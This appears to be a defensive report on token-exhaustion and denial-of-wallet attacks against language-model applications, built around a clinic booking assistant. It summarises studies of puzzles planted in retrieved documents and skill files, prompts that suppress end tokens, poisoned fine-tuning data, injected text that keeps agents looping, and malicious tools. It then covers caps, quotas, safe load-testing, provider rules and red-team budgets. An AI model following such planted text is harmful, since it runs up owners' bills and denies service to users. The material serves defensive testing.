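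Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed the same growth on a small scale in *Persistent Billable State*. Their agent used a search tool to read a three-page document. When they added 400 tokens of padding to the first page only, each of the next three calls to the model contained 404 to 407 extra tokens. When they padded every page, the extra input grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. A large tool result therefore adds to the cost of each later call until the software removes it.

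Caching reduces this cost. At full price, 10.1 million input tokens on Opus 5.5 cost $40.40. If Anthropic's cached rate of 5% of the full price applies to all the repeated text, the 200,000 new tokens cost $0.80 and the 9.9 million repeated tokens cost $1.98. The total is $2.78, a saving of 93%, excluding any fee for storing the text. But the cost of the repeated text still grows with the square of the number of turns, and it already makes up most of the discounted bill.

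The discount is also unreliable. It applies only while the start of the history stays exactly the same and the supplier hasn't deleted its stored copy. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, only about 15% of the input came from the cache on a task's first run, compared with 43% in a set of repeat runs. A team that budgets for the cached price could pay several times as much.

### Denial of service and denial of wallet

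*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in OWASP's list of the ten main security risks for language model applications, describes applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. The results can include denial of service, financial loss and theft of the model, since someone who can send unlimited queries can use the replies to train a copy.

The entry ranked tenth in the 2025 list and ranks sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. A community of practitioners maintains the list, so the change in rank is better evidence of growing concern than of a measured increase in attacks.

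A denial of wallet increases the victim's bill while legitimate users still get their replies. Zhang and colleagues trace the term to research on pay-as-you-go cloud computing. The same prompt can cause this or a denial of service, depending on who pays for the computing. The clinic rents its model by the token, so it would pay for the extra tokens. If it ran the model on its own machine, it would have no per-token bill, but patients would have to wait. When users pay a flat subscription, the company that provides the chatbot pays the extra cost.

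The effect of an attack also depends on the owner's settings. If software automatically rents more machines under heavy load, the service keeps running but the bill increases. A hard spending limit caps the bill but can take the service offline. A red team should therefore report what happens at each limit and how many tokens an attack used.

### Costly inputs and endless outputs

The oldest attacks of this kind predate today's chatbots. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues described "sponge examples", inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. One way is to use unusual spellings, which split into more tokens than common words. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OverThink* that such attacks did not try to preserve the correct answer, so a user could notice something was wrong.

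Later attacks tried to make replies longer. A model normally ends a reply by generating a special end token, and an attacker can search for a prompt that makes this token unlikely. Liu and colleagues tested two such methods on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Engorgio, which needs access to a model's internals to create its prompts, led to replies averaging 282 to 731 tokens, depending on prompt length, compared with 1,158 for ordinary factual questions. Replies to AutoDoS prompts reached 11,585 tokens, but the prompts themselves averaged 5,215 tokens, and a filter that combined a test for unnatural text with a judge model caught all of them.

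An attacker who can add to the training data can trigger very long replies with a simple prompt. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that a model told to repeat a word forever would stop at around the length of the longest reply in its fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o with a single poisoned example for less than $1. Its output under attack rose from about 500 tokens to 16,000, the most it could produce in one reply.

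This would matter to the clinic if it fine-tuned a model on old patient messages, because an attacker might have written one of them. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently. The clinic can check by comparing reply lengths before and after fine-tuning.

### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models gave attackers a better target, because users rarely see how much a model writes before it answers. Kumar and colleagues hid puzzles in documents that a model would retrieve to answer another user's question. The model solved the puzzle, then usually answered the question as well as it would have without the puzzle. The user had no reason to complain, and the application's owner paid for the extra reasoning.

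The most effective puzzles had many small steps that the model could check, so it kept going back to correct itself. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A red team can't judge a prompt's cost by how hard it looks to a person.

On simple reading questions, OpenAI's o1 used 160 reasoning tokens without the attack and 7,440 with it, or 46 times as many. On questions about current facts, it used 570 without the attack and 7,150 with it, or 13 times as many. The attack added about the same number of tokens in both cases, so the multiplier is larger for the reading questions mainly because they originally needed so little reasoning.

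Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. OpenAI's o3-mini used 2,180 reasoning tokens under attack, and the newer GPT-5 used about 3,600. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,710, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900. The puzzles also worked on models they weren't designed for. A puzzle optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than one optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

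Kumar and colleagues also planted puzzles in files that coding agents read. The puzzles were most effective in a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a type of task. Reasoning rose 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the model Kimi K2.6. Claude Code's reasoning rose least, but its output also rose, from 2,495 tokens to 10,545. The agents were writing extra files to solve the puzzle, so a monitor that counted only reasoning would have missed much of the cost. All the finished programs passed their tests.

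Liu and colleagues attacked models directly instead of through documents. They trained a model to write short natural-language puzzles that would keep other models reasoning for as long as possible. Waiting for each reply would have slowed training as the puzzles improved, so they also trained a small predictor to estimate how long a model would reason from its internal state just after it had read the puzzle.

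The version of the attack that averaged 18,759 output tokens used prompts of about 181 tokens. Its output ranged from 2,688 tokens on Kimi K2 to 30,924 on MiniMax-M2. In a test on the open model Qwen3-32B, combined input and output filters flagged only 1.6% of the attacks.

Models can also overthink without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reviews earlier research in which reasoning models keep repeating the same reasoning when a question lacks a necessary fact, instead of saying they can't answer. A patient could cause this by asking to move "the later appointment" when they have only one. The clinic's team should test incomplete and contradictory requests as well as deliberate attacks.

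### Agents that don't stop

An agent usually decides for itself when its task is complete, so it can keep working if it has a bug or someone misleads it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 public code repositories for such bugs. Their software flagged 74 possible endless loops, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the repositories. The true share may be higher because the software looks only for loops that are visible in the code.

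In one project, the program calls the model again each time the model outputs a web search request. It adds each result to the history, so each call is longer than the last, and it has no limit on the number of searches. The popular toolkits for building agents include limits on steps or turns. Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave these limits out, set them so high that they have no effect, or put them around the wrong part of the program.

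Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, deliberately caused loops by planting text that made an agent treat its task as unfinished, such as a claim that it had covered only part of a subject or a demand for another round of checking. Across eight models and 60 tasks, the agents took 3.57 times as many steps on average, and 25 times as many in the worst case. The researchers simulated the tools and allowed the attacker up to 60 attempts on each task, which would be difficult against a live service. But fixed texts, without trial and error, still led agents to take 2.33 times as many steps.

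Tasks with a clear test of success, such as mathematics, were more resistant than open-ended ones. The clinic's assistant should therefore be harder to trap when booking an appointment than when researching which specialist a patient might need.

A malicious tool can do more damage than planted text because the agent has to call it repeatedly. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, changed the text that tools showed to simulated agents. A changed tool made the agent call it several times with very long inputs before returning the real result. Average output per query rose to 57,000–90,000 tokens, or 66 to 658 times the normal amount, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The agents still completed 76–96% of their tasks.

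With 25 of these queries running at once, the key–value cache filled 35–74% of the memory set aside for it, compared with less than 1% normally. Energy use rose about 100 to 560 times. An ordinary workload on the same machine ran at about half its usual speed. The attack therefore caused a denial of service for other users, and the owner had to pay for the resources it used.

Zhang and colleagues ran 69 attack sessions with a known price, which cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. None of the nine ordinary sessions cost more than 2.5 cents, but they used a different task. Among sessions of four calls each, attacks cost at most 1.31 times as much as ordinary sessions. The large bills came mainly from agents that kept making calls, and much less from the padding in any one result.

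### Comparing the multipliers

The headline figures measure different things, and only some of them are close to an amplification factor.

| Study | Largest figure | What it compares | Other results from the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 46× | Reasoning tokens with and without a planted puzzle | 1× to 13× on the other sets of questions |
| Liu and colleagues | 287× | Output tokens and input tokens of the same request | About 7× the output of ordinary questions |
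| Xu and colleagues | 25× | Steps with and without planted text | 3.9× as many tokens on average |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658× | Output tokens with a malicious tool and an honest one | 66× in the weakest case |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293× | All input in a session and the input of its first call | 0.9× to 1.3× the cost in sessions of equal length |

The largest number in the table, the ratio of total input to first input, is the least useful for estimating a bill. In every long session the model processes the history again, so a legitimate session would also have a high ratio. Zhou and colleagues' 658-fold increase does compare an attack with ordinary use, but the ordinary reply was only 87 tokens long.

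The studies also differ on which attack is strongest. Kumar and colleagues tried the method from *ReasoningBomb* on o1, and it increased reasoning by only 12%. Zhou and colleagues put OverThink's puzzles into users' questions to tool-using agents, which produced at most about 13,000 tokens. In both cases, the researchers tested a rival attack in a setting it wasn't designed for. A team can learn more by asking how an attacker could reach its own product. The clinic's patients can type messages but can't edit the booking system's replies, so direct prompts matter more there than malicious tools, unless the clinic connects the assistant to an outside service.

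### Which defences work against which attacks?

Filters that look for harmful content are of little use, because the attack text can be something harmless, such as a Sudoku. Three commercial and open-source filters flagged none of the attacks that Kumar and colleagues gave them. The monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested caught less than 3% of their tool attacks. Paraphrasing retrieved documents worked better. Under one version of OverThink, it cut the model's reasoning from about six times the normal amount to half the normal amount. Under another, it left reasoning at 1.5 times the normal amount. But accuracy fell from 60% to 50% in the first case and to 40% in the second.

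Resource limits are more dependable because they don't require the software to recognise an attack. The ratings below are based on the experiments and on inferences from how each attack works.

| Attack | Input cap | Output and reasoning cap | Cost quota per user | Loop detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-costly input | Effective if it counts tokens | Little effect | Limits each account | No effect |
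| Prompt for long output or reasoning | Fails if the prompt is short | Effective | Limits each account | No effect on a single reply |
| Puzzle planted in a document | Fails if the puzzle is short | Effective if it includes reasoning | Uses up an innocent user's quota | No effect on a single reply |
| Agent or tool loop | Slows growth if it covers tool results | Limits each call but not the whole run | May use up an innocent user's quota | Effective |
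| Poisoned fine-tuning data | No effect | Effective | May use up innocent users' quotas | No effect on a single reply |

An input cap should apply to everything the model reads, including fetched records and tool results. OWASP recommends checking the size of inputs, but checking only the patient's message would miss the question that causes the system to fetch 200,000 tokens of records.

An output cap that doesn't count hidden reasoning misses the largest part of the cost. Even a strict cap only reduces the damage. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, attacks that made up 10% of requests took 64.3% of the computing time with a cap of 32,000 tokens and 27.4% with a cap of 4,000. A cap on each reply also does little against a loop, because an agent that makes ten calls can use ten times the limit.

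Reasoning budgets let the owner decide in advance how much a model may think about a request. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the budget from the user's question alone, since a planted document could otherwise cause the system to choose a more expensive setting. The clinic could give most requests to move an appointment a small fixed budget.

A per-user quota should limit cost rather than the number of messages. The cost of a reply can't be known in advance, so the software should reserve the maximum at the start and release whatever the reply doesn't use. Otherwise a patient could start 50 expensive requests before the first one counted against the quota. An attacker with many accounts can still get around the limit. If the attack comes from a planted document, the quota protects the clinic but locks out the patient. With a quota of $1 a day and replies at 39 cents, the lockout would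 come on the third message.

Loop detection can count an agent's steps or measure how fast its input grows. Zhang and colleagues tested a set of four limits on total input, input growth, number of tool calls and cost. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the team replayed. In the middle setting, the growth check flagged a jump of more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or more than three times the size of the first input. It wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 ordinary sessions.

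A plain ceiling of 20,000 input tokens did nearly as well. It stopped all six types of attack and none of the ordinary sessions. But it acted later, after an attack had reached about 26% of its cost, compared with 5% for a version of the growth check. A small organisation could reasonably start with the ceiling if its own tasks fit under it.

The software can also shorten the history. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that kept every tool result, deleted old results, or replaced them with short factual summaries. Keeping everything cost 21–36% more than the alternatives. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries completed 10 of 12 at one supplier and 11 of 12 at another, while agents that deleted old results completed only 2 of 12 at each. Summaries worked better than deletion, but they don't limit how many calls an agent makes.

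These protections seem to be rare in public code for connecting models to tools. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects and found at least one of the four kinds of limit in 17, and only one project limited cost. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because the maintainers of one widely used toolkit replied that the application running the model is responsible for such limits. The clinic shouldn't assume that a tool's developer has set these limits.

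### When the limits cause the harm

A limit tight enough to stop every attack will also stop some legitimate work. In Liu and colleagues' tests, problems from a mathematics competition produced an average of 11,926 output tokens, and 18,136 on DeepSeek-R1. The attack average was only 1.57 times the competition average, so no cap could reliably separate attacks from competition problems. A cap of 4,000 tokens would cut off many correct solutions. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the owner may pay for thousands of tokens and get no answer.

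Limits on steps have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five consecutive tool turns, and it interrupted all 60 of their legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. When they relaxed this limit for sessions whose history grew normally, it interrupted none of those tasks, and the complete set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

The researchers also tested a spending limit of 10 cents per task on 24 legitimate tasks. It stopped nine of them, each after the agent had completed nine of ten stages, so nearly all the money spent on those tasks was wasted. Another version could release up to 16 cents as the software confirmed that the agent was making progress. The agent completed 22 tasks under this version, compared with 13 under the fixed limit. The extra money may explain the improvement, since the researchers didn't test a fixed limit of 16 cents.

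The objection to tight caps is strongest for general assistants and research agents, which must handle hard tasks their developers can't predict. It is much weaker for the clinic. If booking an appointment never needs more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning and output, a cap at that level wouldn't interrupt any bookings. With 3,000 tokens of input, the most expensive message on Opus 5.5 would then cost 3.2 cents, twice the normal price. A limit of 100 messages a day would also become effective, because no patient could run up more than $3.20 a day. The clinic should first test the cap on a varied set of real requests, including confusing ones, to see how many it cuts short.

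A hard spending limit on the whole account carries a different risk. Suppose the clinic sets it at $50 a day and has no other limits. An attacker whose messages cost 39 cents each can use up the budget with about 130 messages, or in a little over two hours at one message a minute. The assistant then stops working for every patient until the next day, so the limit has capped the clinic's daily bill but turned a denial of wallet into a denial of service.

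The account limit should therefore take effect last, after the limits on each message, task and patient. An alert at half the daily budget would give staff time to block the account responsible. OWASP also recommends "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of the service running under heavy load. The clinic's software could switch to GPT-6 Luna, on which a reply of 18,759 tokens costs about one cent, or show patients a booking form that doesn't use a model.

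## How can a team test for exhaustion without causing an outage?

A red team can learn most of what it needs to know about exhaustion from single requests. It measures how much computing power one attack uses, then calculates how many attacks the system could handle. Sending a flood of requests instead can take down the live service, sometimes from a test system the team believed was separate.

### How a test takes down the live service

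The clinic's test copy and live assistant may share a booking database or a physical server, as well as a supplier account. Before the test, the team should list everything the two versions share and separate what it can. A second API key doesn't help if the supplier sets one usage limit for the whole organisation. In that case, the team has to request a separate allowance or limit the test to a small part of the shared one.

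Retries can turn a brief overload into a long one. Suppose the harness makes up to five attempts at a failing call, the assistant's software makes up to three attempts for each of those, and the library that contacts the model makes up to three for each of the software's attempts. One failing message can then produce 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 calls, and 200 messages can produce 9,000. Only one layer should retry. It should wait longer after each failure, add a random delay so that the calls don't all repeat at once, and stop after a few attempts.

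Timeouts can multiply the load in an exhaustion test. Suppose an attack triggers a reply that takes ten minutes, but the harness times out after one. The harness records a failure and sends the prompt again, while the server may still be generating the first reply. After three retries, four long replies may be running at once. The team should check that cancelling a request stops the work on the server.

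The assistant may also use services that charge for each call. If it texts a confirmation for every booking at 5 cents a text, 10,000 test bookings cost $500, which doesn't appear on the model's bill. The test may also use up the clinic's daily allowance of texts, so that real patients get no reminders. The team can avoid both problems by replacing these services with stubs, which return a recorded answer after a realistic delay.

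Even a light test can cause an outage if it runs on the live assistant's account, because the supplier may mistake it for abuse and suspend the account. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, its model rental service, for up to 30 days for automated abuse checks. For most OpenAI models, it keeps the traffic that a classifier flags. Microsoft says the automated checks on its Azure cloud occasionally flag legitimate tests. It advises customers to reply with their written authorisation and a description of the test, so the team should have both ready.

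### A staged procedure

1. Build a copy of the assistant with the live version's settings, its own supplier account, a hard spending limit and stubs for paid tools. Agree on the stop conditions, which are measurable events that halt the exercise, and practise stopping with one request running.
2. Confirm that the limits work on ordinary traffic. OWASP AI Exchange warns that testers otherwise can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.
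3. Send a few hundred ordinary requests, one at a time, covering the full range of tasks. Record the tokens, time, memory, database queries and paid tool calls that each one uses.
4. Send attacking requests one at a time, with a cap on output, and let each one finish. Repeat each attack about 20 times, because the length of the reply varies.
5. Calculate the amplification factor from the averages, separately for each resource, because an attack that takes 30 times the model time might make 200 times as many database queries.
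6. Calculate how many attacks would exhaust each resource. The resource that runs out first sets the predicted failure point.
7. Raise the load only if the prediction is too uncertain to act on. Run one attack alongside a steady stream of ordinary requests, then two, four and eight at once, and stop as soon as the results settle the question.

Many exercises can end at the sixth step. If the calculation shows that a few dozen prompts an hour would stall the assistant, the clinic needs a tighter cap, and a more exact number wouldn't change that.

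### When to stop

If the team does raise the load, ordinary requests should run throughout, because they show what a patient would experience. The harness should check the stop conditions automatically. These thresholds are examples for the clinic:

| Measure | Normal level | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 95% of ordinary replies arrive within 6 seconds | Fewer than 95% arrive within 12 seconds, for two minutes |
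| Error rate | 0.2% of ordinary requests fail | More than 2% fail over five minutes |
| Spending | The amount predicted for the step | A step costs twice its prediction, or the total reaches 80% of the budget |
| Live assistant | Its usual speed and error rate | It slows down or fails for no known reason |
| Safety checks | The filter checks every reply | Any reply goes out unchecked |

A failure percentage is a useful stopping rule only if it is calculated from enough requests. At 900 ordinary requests an hour, a five-minute window contains 75, so two failures (about 2.7%) stop the test. At one request a minute, the same window contains only five, so a single failure is already 20%.

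The spending threshold needs a margin, because requests already under way still add to the bill. Fifty requests on Claude Opus 5.5, each with a cap of 32,000 output tokens, can add $32 after the team stops sending them.

The last row of the table covers a fault that single requests can't reveal. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) describes load tests with SGLang, software for running language models. With 64 users at once, the server's standard method of clearing its memory caused it to drop 18.38% of its safety checks. With protected memory, it ran for six hours without dropping any. An attacker could exploit this fault by sending a flood of harmless requests to get harmful ones past a safety filter, so a team that relies on such a filter has good reason to test it under load.

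### From one request to a failure point

Suppose the clinic considers running an open model on its own server. On the test copy, an ordinary request takes 2 seconds and the worst attack takes 60 seconds on average, so the amplification factor is 30. In the busiest hour, patients send 900 ordinary requests, which take up 1,800 of the hour's 3,600 seconds. The number of attacks that would fill the remaining time is:

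(3,600 − 900 × 2) / 60 = 30 per hour

One person sending a prompt every two minutes could do that.

Patients would notice the attack well before then, because everyone behind a long request has to wait for it. If the server handles one request at a time and requests arrive at random, the average wait is:

λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

λ is the number of requests per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared processing times, and ρ is the share of the time that the server is busy. Because the times are squared, a few long requests can raise the average wait a lot. Without attacks, the average wait is 1 second. With 7 attacks an hour, it is just over 10 seconds. With 15, it is 32 seconds, even though the server is still idle a quarter of the time. If the clinic counts an average wait of 10 seconds as a failure, 7 attacks an hour are enough to cause one.

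For a rented model, the calculation uses the supplier's limit on tokens per minute instead of the server's time. If the limit is 80,000 output tokens a minute, ordinary messages use 3,000 of those and each attack uses 6,000, the clinic reaches the limit at about 13 attacks a minute.

The prediction for the clinic's own server is probably too pessimistic, because it ignores batching. Most servers generate the next token of many replies together, so an attack that takes 60 seconds on its own may use only a small part of the server's capacity. But long replies fill the memory, so fewer requests fit in each batch. The team can measure both effects by running one, two, four and eight attacks at once.

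Automatic scaling (renting extra servers as traffic rises) may prevent the predicted outage but increase the bill. Even then, a new server can take minutes to load a large model while patients wait. The test copy should have a low limit on how many servers it can add.

A connected service can fail while the model is almost idle. If the booking database accepts 20 connections at once and a broad question holds one for three minutes, 20 such questions in quick succession lock everyone out, including the receptionists, who don't use the assistant. Patients who get no answer may also resend their message, which adds traffic that the single-request tests didn't measure.

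### What cloud providers allow

A harmless test can still break the cloud provider's rules. Providers wrote these rules mostly with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks in mind, in which many computers flood one target with traffic.

Microsoft bans denial-of-service testing but encourages customers to test how their own applications handle surges in traffic. An earlier version of its rules, the *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*, specified that customers could generate the traffic they would expect in normal business, including surges. Microsoft can interrupt even a valid test and can suspend the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

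AWS's *Amazon EC2 Testing Policy*, which covers tests run from Amazon's rented servers, distinguishes stress tests, which send a large volume of traffic that the target should be able to handle, from DDoS tests, which are meant to overwhelm it. Under AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy*, only approved companies may run a DDoS test. They may send at most 50,000 requests per second, and AWS can have the test stopped at any time. AWS also treats the results as its confidential information, so a team should check what it may publish before promising a public report.

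According to its *Cloud Security FAQ*, Google lets customers run penetration tests on their own projects without notifying the company. But Google also forbids them from disrupting its services, and from testing those services for limitations unless the contract expressly permits it.

| Provider | Bans | Allows without approval | Requires approval or notice for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure) | All denial-of-service tests by customers; automated tests with excessive traffic | Penetration and surge tests of the customer's own application | DDoS simulations, which go through one of four approved partners |
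| AWS | DDoS simulations from its EC2 servers; security tests of AWS's own services | Penetration tests of the customer's own account; stress tests within its limits | Larger stress tests (14 business days ahead); red team and capture-the-flag events; DDoS simulations outside the standard terms (14 days ahead) |
| Google Cloud | Disrupting its services; looking for their limits without permission | Penetration tests that affect only the customer's own projects | Any test of Google's own services, which the contract must permit |

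Exceptions apply to some regions and products. In China, Microsoft requires an approval form and seven days' notice for penetration tests on Azure. AWS doesn't let customers run penetration tests on Connect Customer, its contact-centre service. An outside red team needs the customer's written authorisation before testing anything on Azure, and Microsoft won't grant this on the customer's behalf.

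These rules are a poor fit for language models. Thirty prompts an hour could stall the clinic's server, though that rate is far below 50,000 requests a second. Microsoft bans tests that "determine, demonstrate, or simulate" a denial of service, which could cover even a few prompts that need a lot of computation. Measuring the cost of one capped request in the clinic's own application seems safe under that wording. Raising the load until requests fail probably isn't, even on a test copy. Before doing that, the team should describe the test to the provider in writing and wait for an answer. If the clinic rents its model through a cloud provider, the model developer's terms may also apply.

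### What bug bounties allow

AI developers also publish rules for outsiders who test their products. Bug bounty programmes pay these testers for reporting flaws, but most programmes discourage denial-of-service attacks.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy excludes denial-of-service attacks from rewards. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its guidelines, which include avoiding these attacks and tools that generate a lot of traffic. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also excludes denial of service, and Microsoft asks researchers to include "MSOBB" in the names of their test accounts where possible, to identify them as research accounts. Under a July 2024 version of OpenAI's rules, researchers must not disrupt systems or harm the experience of users. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's separate safety bounty follows the same rules with some additions,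 one of which is relevant to tests of agents. OpenAI says that when a test involves outside tools, researchers must comply with the terms of the companies that run them.

Google is an exception. Its AI bounty covers attacks that cause persistent denial of service, SecurityWeek reports. A researcher might show, for example, that one malicious document leaves an assistant permanently unusable. They can do this on their own account, without slowing the service for anyone else.

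### Should a team ever test the live service?

The argument for testing on the live service is that a copy can give misleading results. A copy often has smaller servers, different limits and hardly any data. A broad question that fetches 200,000 tokens from the clinic's real records may fetch only 2,000 from a database of 50 invented patients. Someone may also have set a spending cap on the copy and forgotten to set one on the live assistant.

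The team can fix much of this without touching the live service. It can fill the copy with as many invented records as the clinic has real ones, and rent full-size servers for an afternoon. To check that a cap is active in production, it can send a single message slightly over the limit and see whether the software rejects it. With the owner's consent, this check carries very little risk.

Load-testing the live service is defensible only if the team can't get the answer from a full-size copy and the answer would change what the owner does. The owner and every affected provider should agree to the test beforehand. The planned load should stay well below the predicted failure point, and someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it throughout. Patients also need another way to book, such as a phone line with enough staff. If people rely on the service in emergencies, the team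 shouldn't load-test the live version at all.

Testing on a Sunday night puts fewer patients at risk, but the server then has more spare capacity than on a Monday morning. The team can add invented bookings to bring traffic up to Monday's level, but this uses up the spare capacity that made Sunday safer. If an organisation has many servers, it is better to take one out of service for an hour and test that, with the real configuration and no real users.

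## What does red teaming cost, and how do budgets go wrong?

In a small exercise like the clinic's, people usually cost far more than computing. Computing can cost more than people when a team tests agents that work for hours, so the clinic can't simply copy another organisation's budget.

### A budget for the clinic

Suppose the team makes 10,000 attempts to get private data out of the assistant. Each attempt is a five-turn conversation, and each turn adds 1,000 tokens. The software resends the conversation history with each turn, so the model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens per attempt, or 150 million for all 10,000. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the attempts cost $300.

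The judge model flags 500 of the conversations as possible leaks. A person needs about six minutes to read each one, look up the record and decide whether the leak is real, so the review takes 50 hours. At $100 an hour, it costs $5,000.

The full budget also includes the cost of the model that writes the attacks. In the automated red teaming system described in *AMT-X* (2026), the attacking model accounted for 31% of the model spending and the targets for the rest. The table uses that share, and its other figures are illustrative.

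| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 150 million tokens | $300 |
| Attacking model | 31% of the combined bill for attacker and target | $135 |
| Judge model | Reads each finished conversation once (50 million tokens) | $100 |
| Test environment | A copy of the booking system for two weeks | $200 |
| Expert time | 80 hours to plan, write attacks and report | $8,000 |
| Review of flagged results | 50 hours | $5,000 |
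| Retest after fixes | 2,000 attempts and 20 hours of work | $2,100 |

The total is about $15,800, and people's time accounts for 95% of it. A higher token price is unlikely to change that, because all the model usage, including the retest, costs about $640. The price would have to rise to about $47 per million tokens for model usage to cost as much as people's time.

Longer runs can make tokens cost more than people. Suppose the assistant were an agent that took 50 turns per run, with each turn adding 2,000 tokens and reprocessing all the earlier ones. 10,000 runs would then process 25.5 billion tokens, and the target alone would cost $51,000. With a discount on repeated text like the one for Opus 5.5, that bill would fall to about $4,450, and people would again cost more.

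The balance between staff and model costs also shifts when the clinic repeats an exercise. If the attacks already exist and a text search for canaries finds most of the leaks, a monthly repeat might need only five hours of someone's time. That would cost $500, about the same as the models.

None of this covers accidents. The thief who used METR's stolen key spent far more than the clinic's whole budget, and the team still has to pay its staff if an incident forces it to pause testing.

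### What other teams have paid

Automated attacks on chat models are cheap. *AMT-X* reports spending $2.80 on 42 attacks, or about 7 cents each, but this covers only the attacking and target models. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes software that searches for better ways to attack a model. One five-day search cost an estimated $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for 360 hours of graphics processor time to run the attacker, target and judge. Usage fees for a commercial model were only about $10, so a budget based on those fees alone would have missed almost the entire cost.

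Agents cost more, and their cost is harder to predict. *AIRTBench* (2025) tested how well AI agents could act as red teamers. The average run cost $0.13 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $6.70 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest success rate. Successful runs typically cost no more than $6.06, while failed ones cost up to $133.35. Failed runs can cost more because the agent may continue until it reaches a limit instead of stopping early.

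The largest published cost with a detailed breakdown is for testing agents' abilities rather than their security, but agents use tokens in much the same way in both kinds of test. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. The average cost per evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

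On that same benchmark, one combination of model and agent software cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Labour was expensive too. Before the team built shared software for it, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week, or $4,000 at the clinic's rate of $100 an hour.

Costs were still high in 2026. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and that a version with images costs over $2,200 on the most expensive of three models. Those prices are for a single attempt at each task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a $22,000 set of tests in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the agent's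 configuration. A team should measure the cost of a few runs with its own agent before relying on anyone else's average.

Human testing at scale costs even more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on AI agents over about a month. The organisers also had to run the platform and check the entries.

Irregular runs thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours, usually including tests of an older model for comparison. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives Irregular's average cost per run as under $1 for easy challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones. At those rates, 5,000 simulations would cost under $5,000 for easy challenges and up to $100,000 for most hard ones.

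Reading the transcripts would be harder than paying for them. At ten minutes each, 5,000 transcripts would take 833 hours to read, or nearly three days of round-the-clock work for 12 people. Irregular considers manual review insufficient at this volume but still necessary.

### Why tests get more expensive as models get cheaper

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 study of five benchmarks in maths, science and games, which found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on one maths competition to 1,000-fold.

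Red teams don't get the full benefit of this because they have to test new models, which cost more than current models that only match older ones' abilities. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in Kapoor and colleagues' study, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens in September 2025. Fable 5.2 costs about half as much, so token prices have fallen far less than 13-fold for someone who always tests Anthropic's most expensive public model.

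Over the same period, evaluators began letting agents use many more tokens. In one set of hacking tests, AISI used to limit agents to 2.5 million tokens per task, and now also tests them with 50 million. A run that reaches the higher limit uses 20 times as many tokens at about half the price per token, so it costs nearly 11 times as much.

The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. It also notes that the same capabilities soon become much cheaper to use. A red team shouldn't dismiss an attack because it costs $1,300 to carry out. A year later, the same attack would cost $100 if the cost of attacks falls as quickly as the cost of achieving Epoch AI's benchmark scores, though nobody has established that it does.

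### How small budgets hide what a model can do

An agent that runs out of tokens scores zero, even if it would have succeeded an hour later. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of token limits using the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

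About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens could break into one simulated network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have reported that no model could break into it at all. The limit also affects forecasts, because the time horizon of new models rose about 60% faster over the past year when AISI measured it with a larger token budget.

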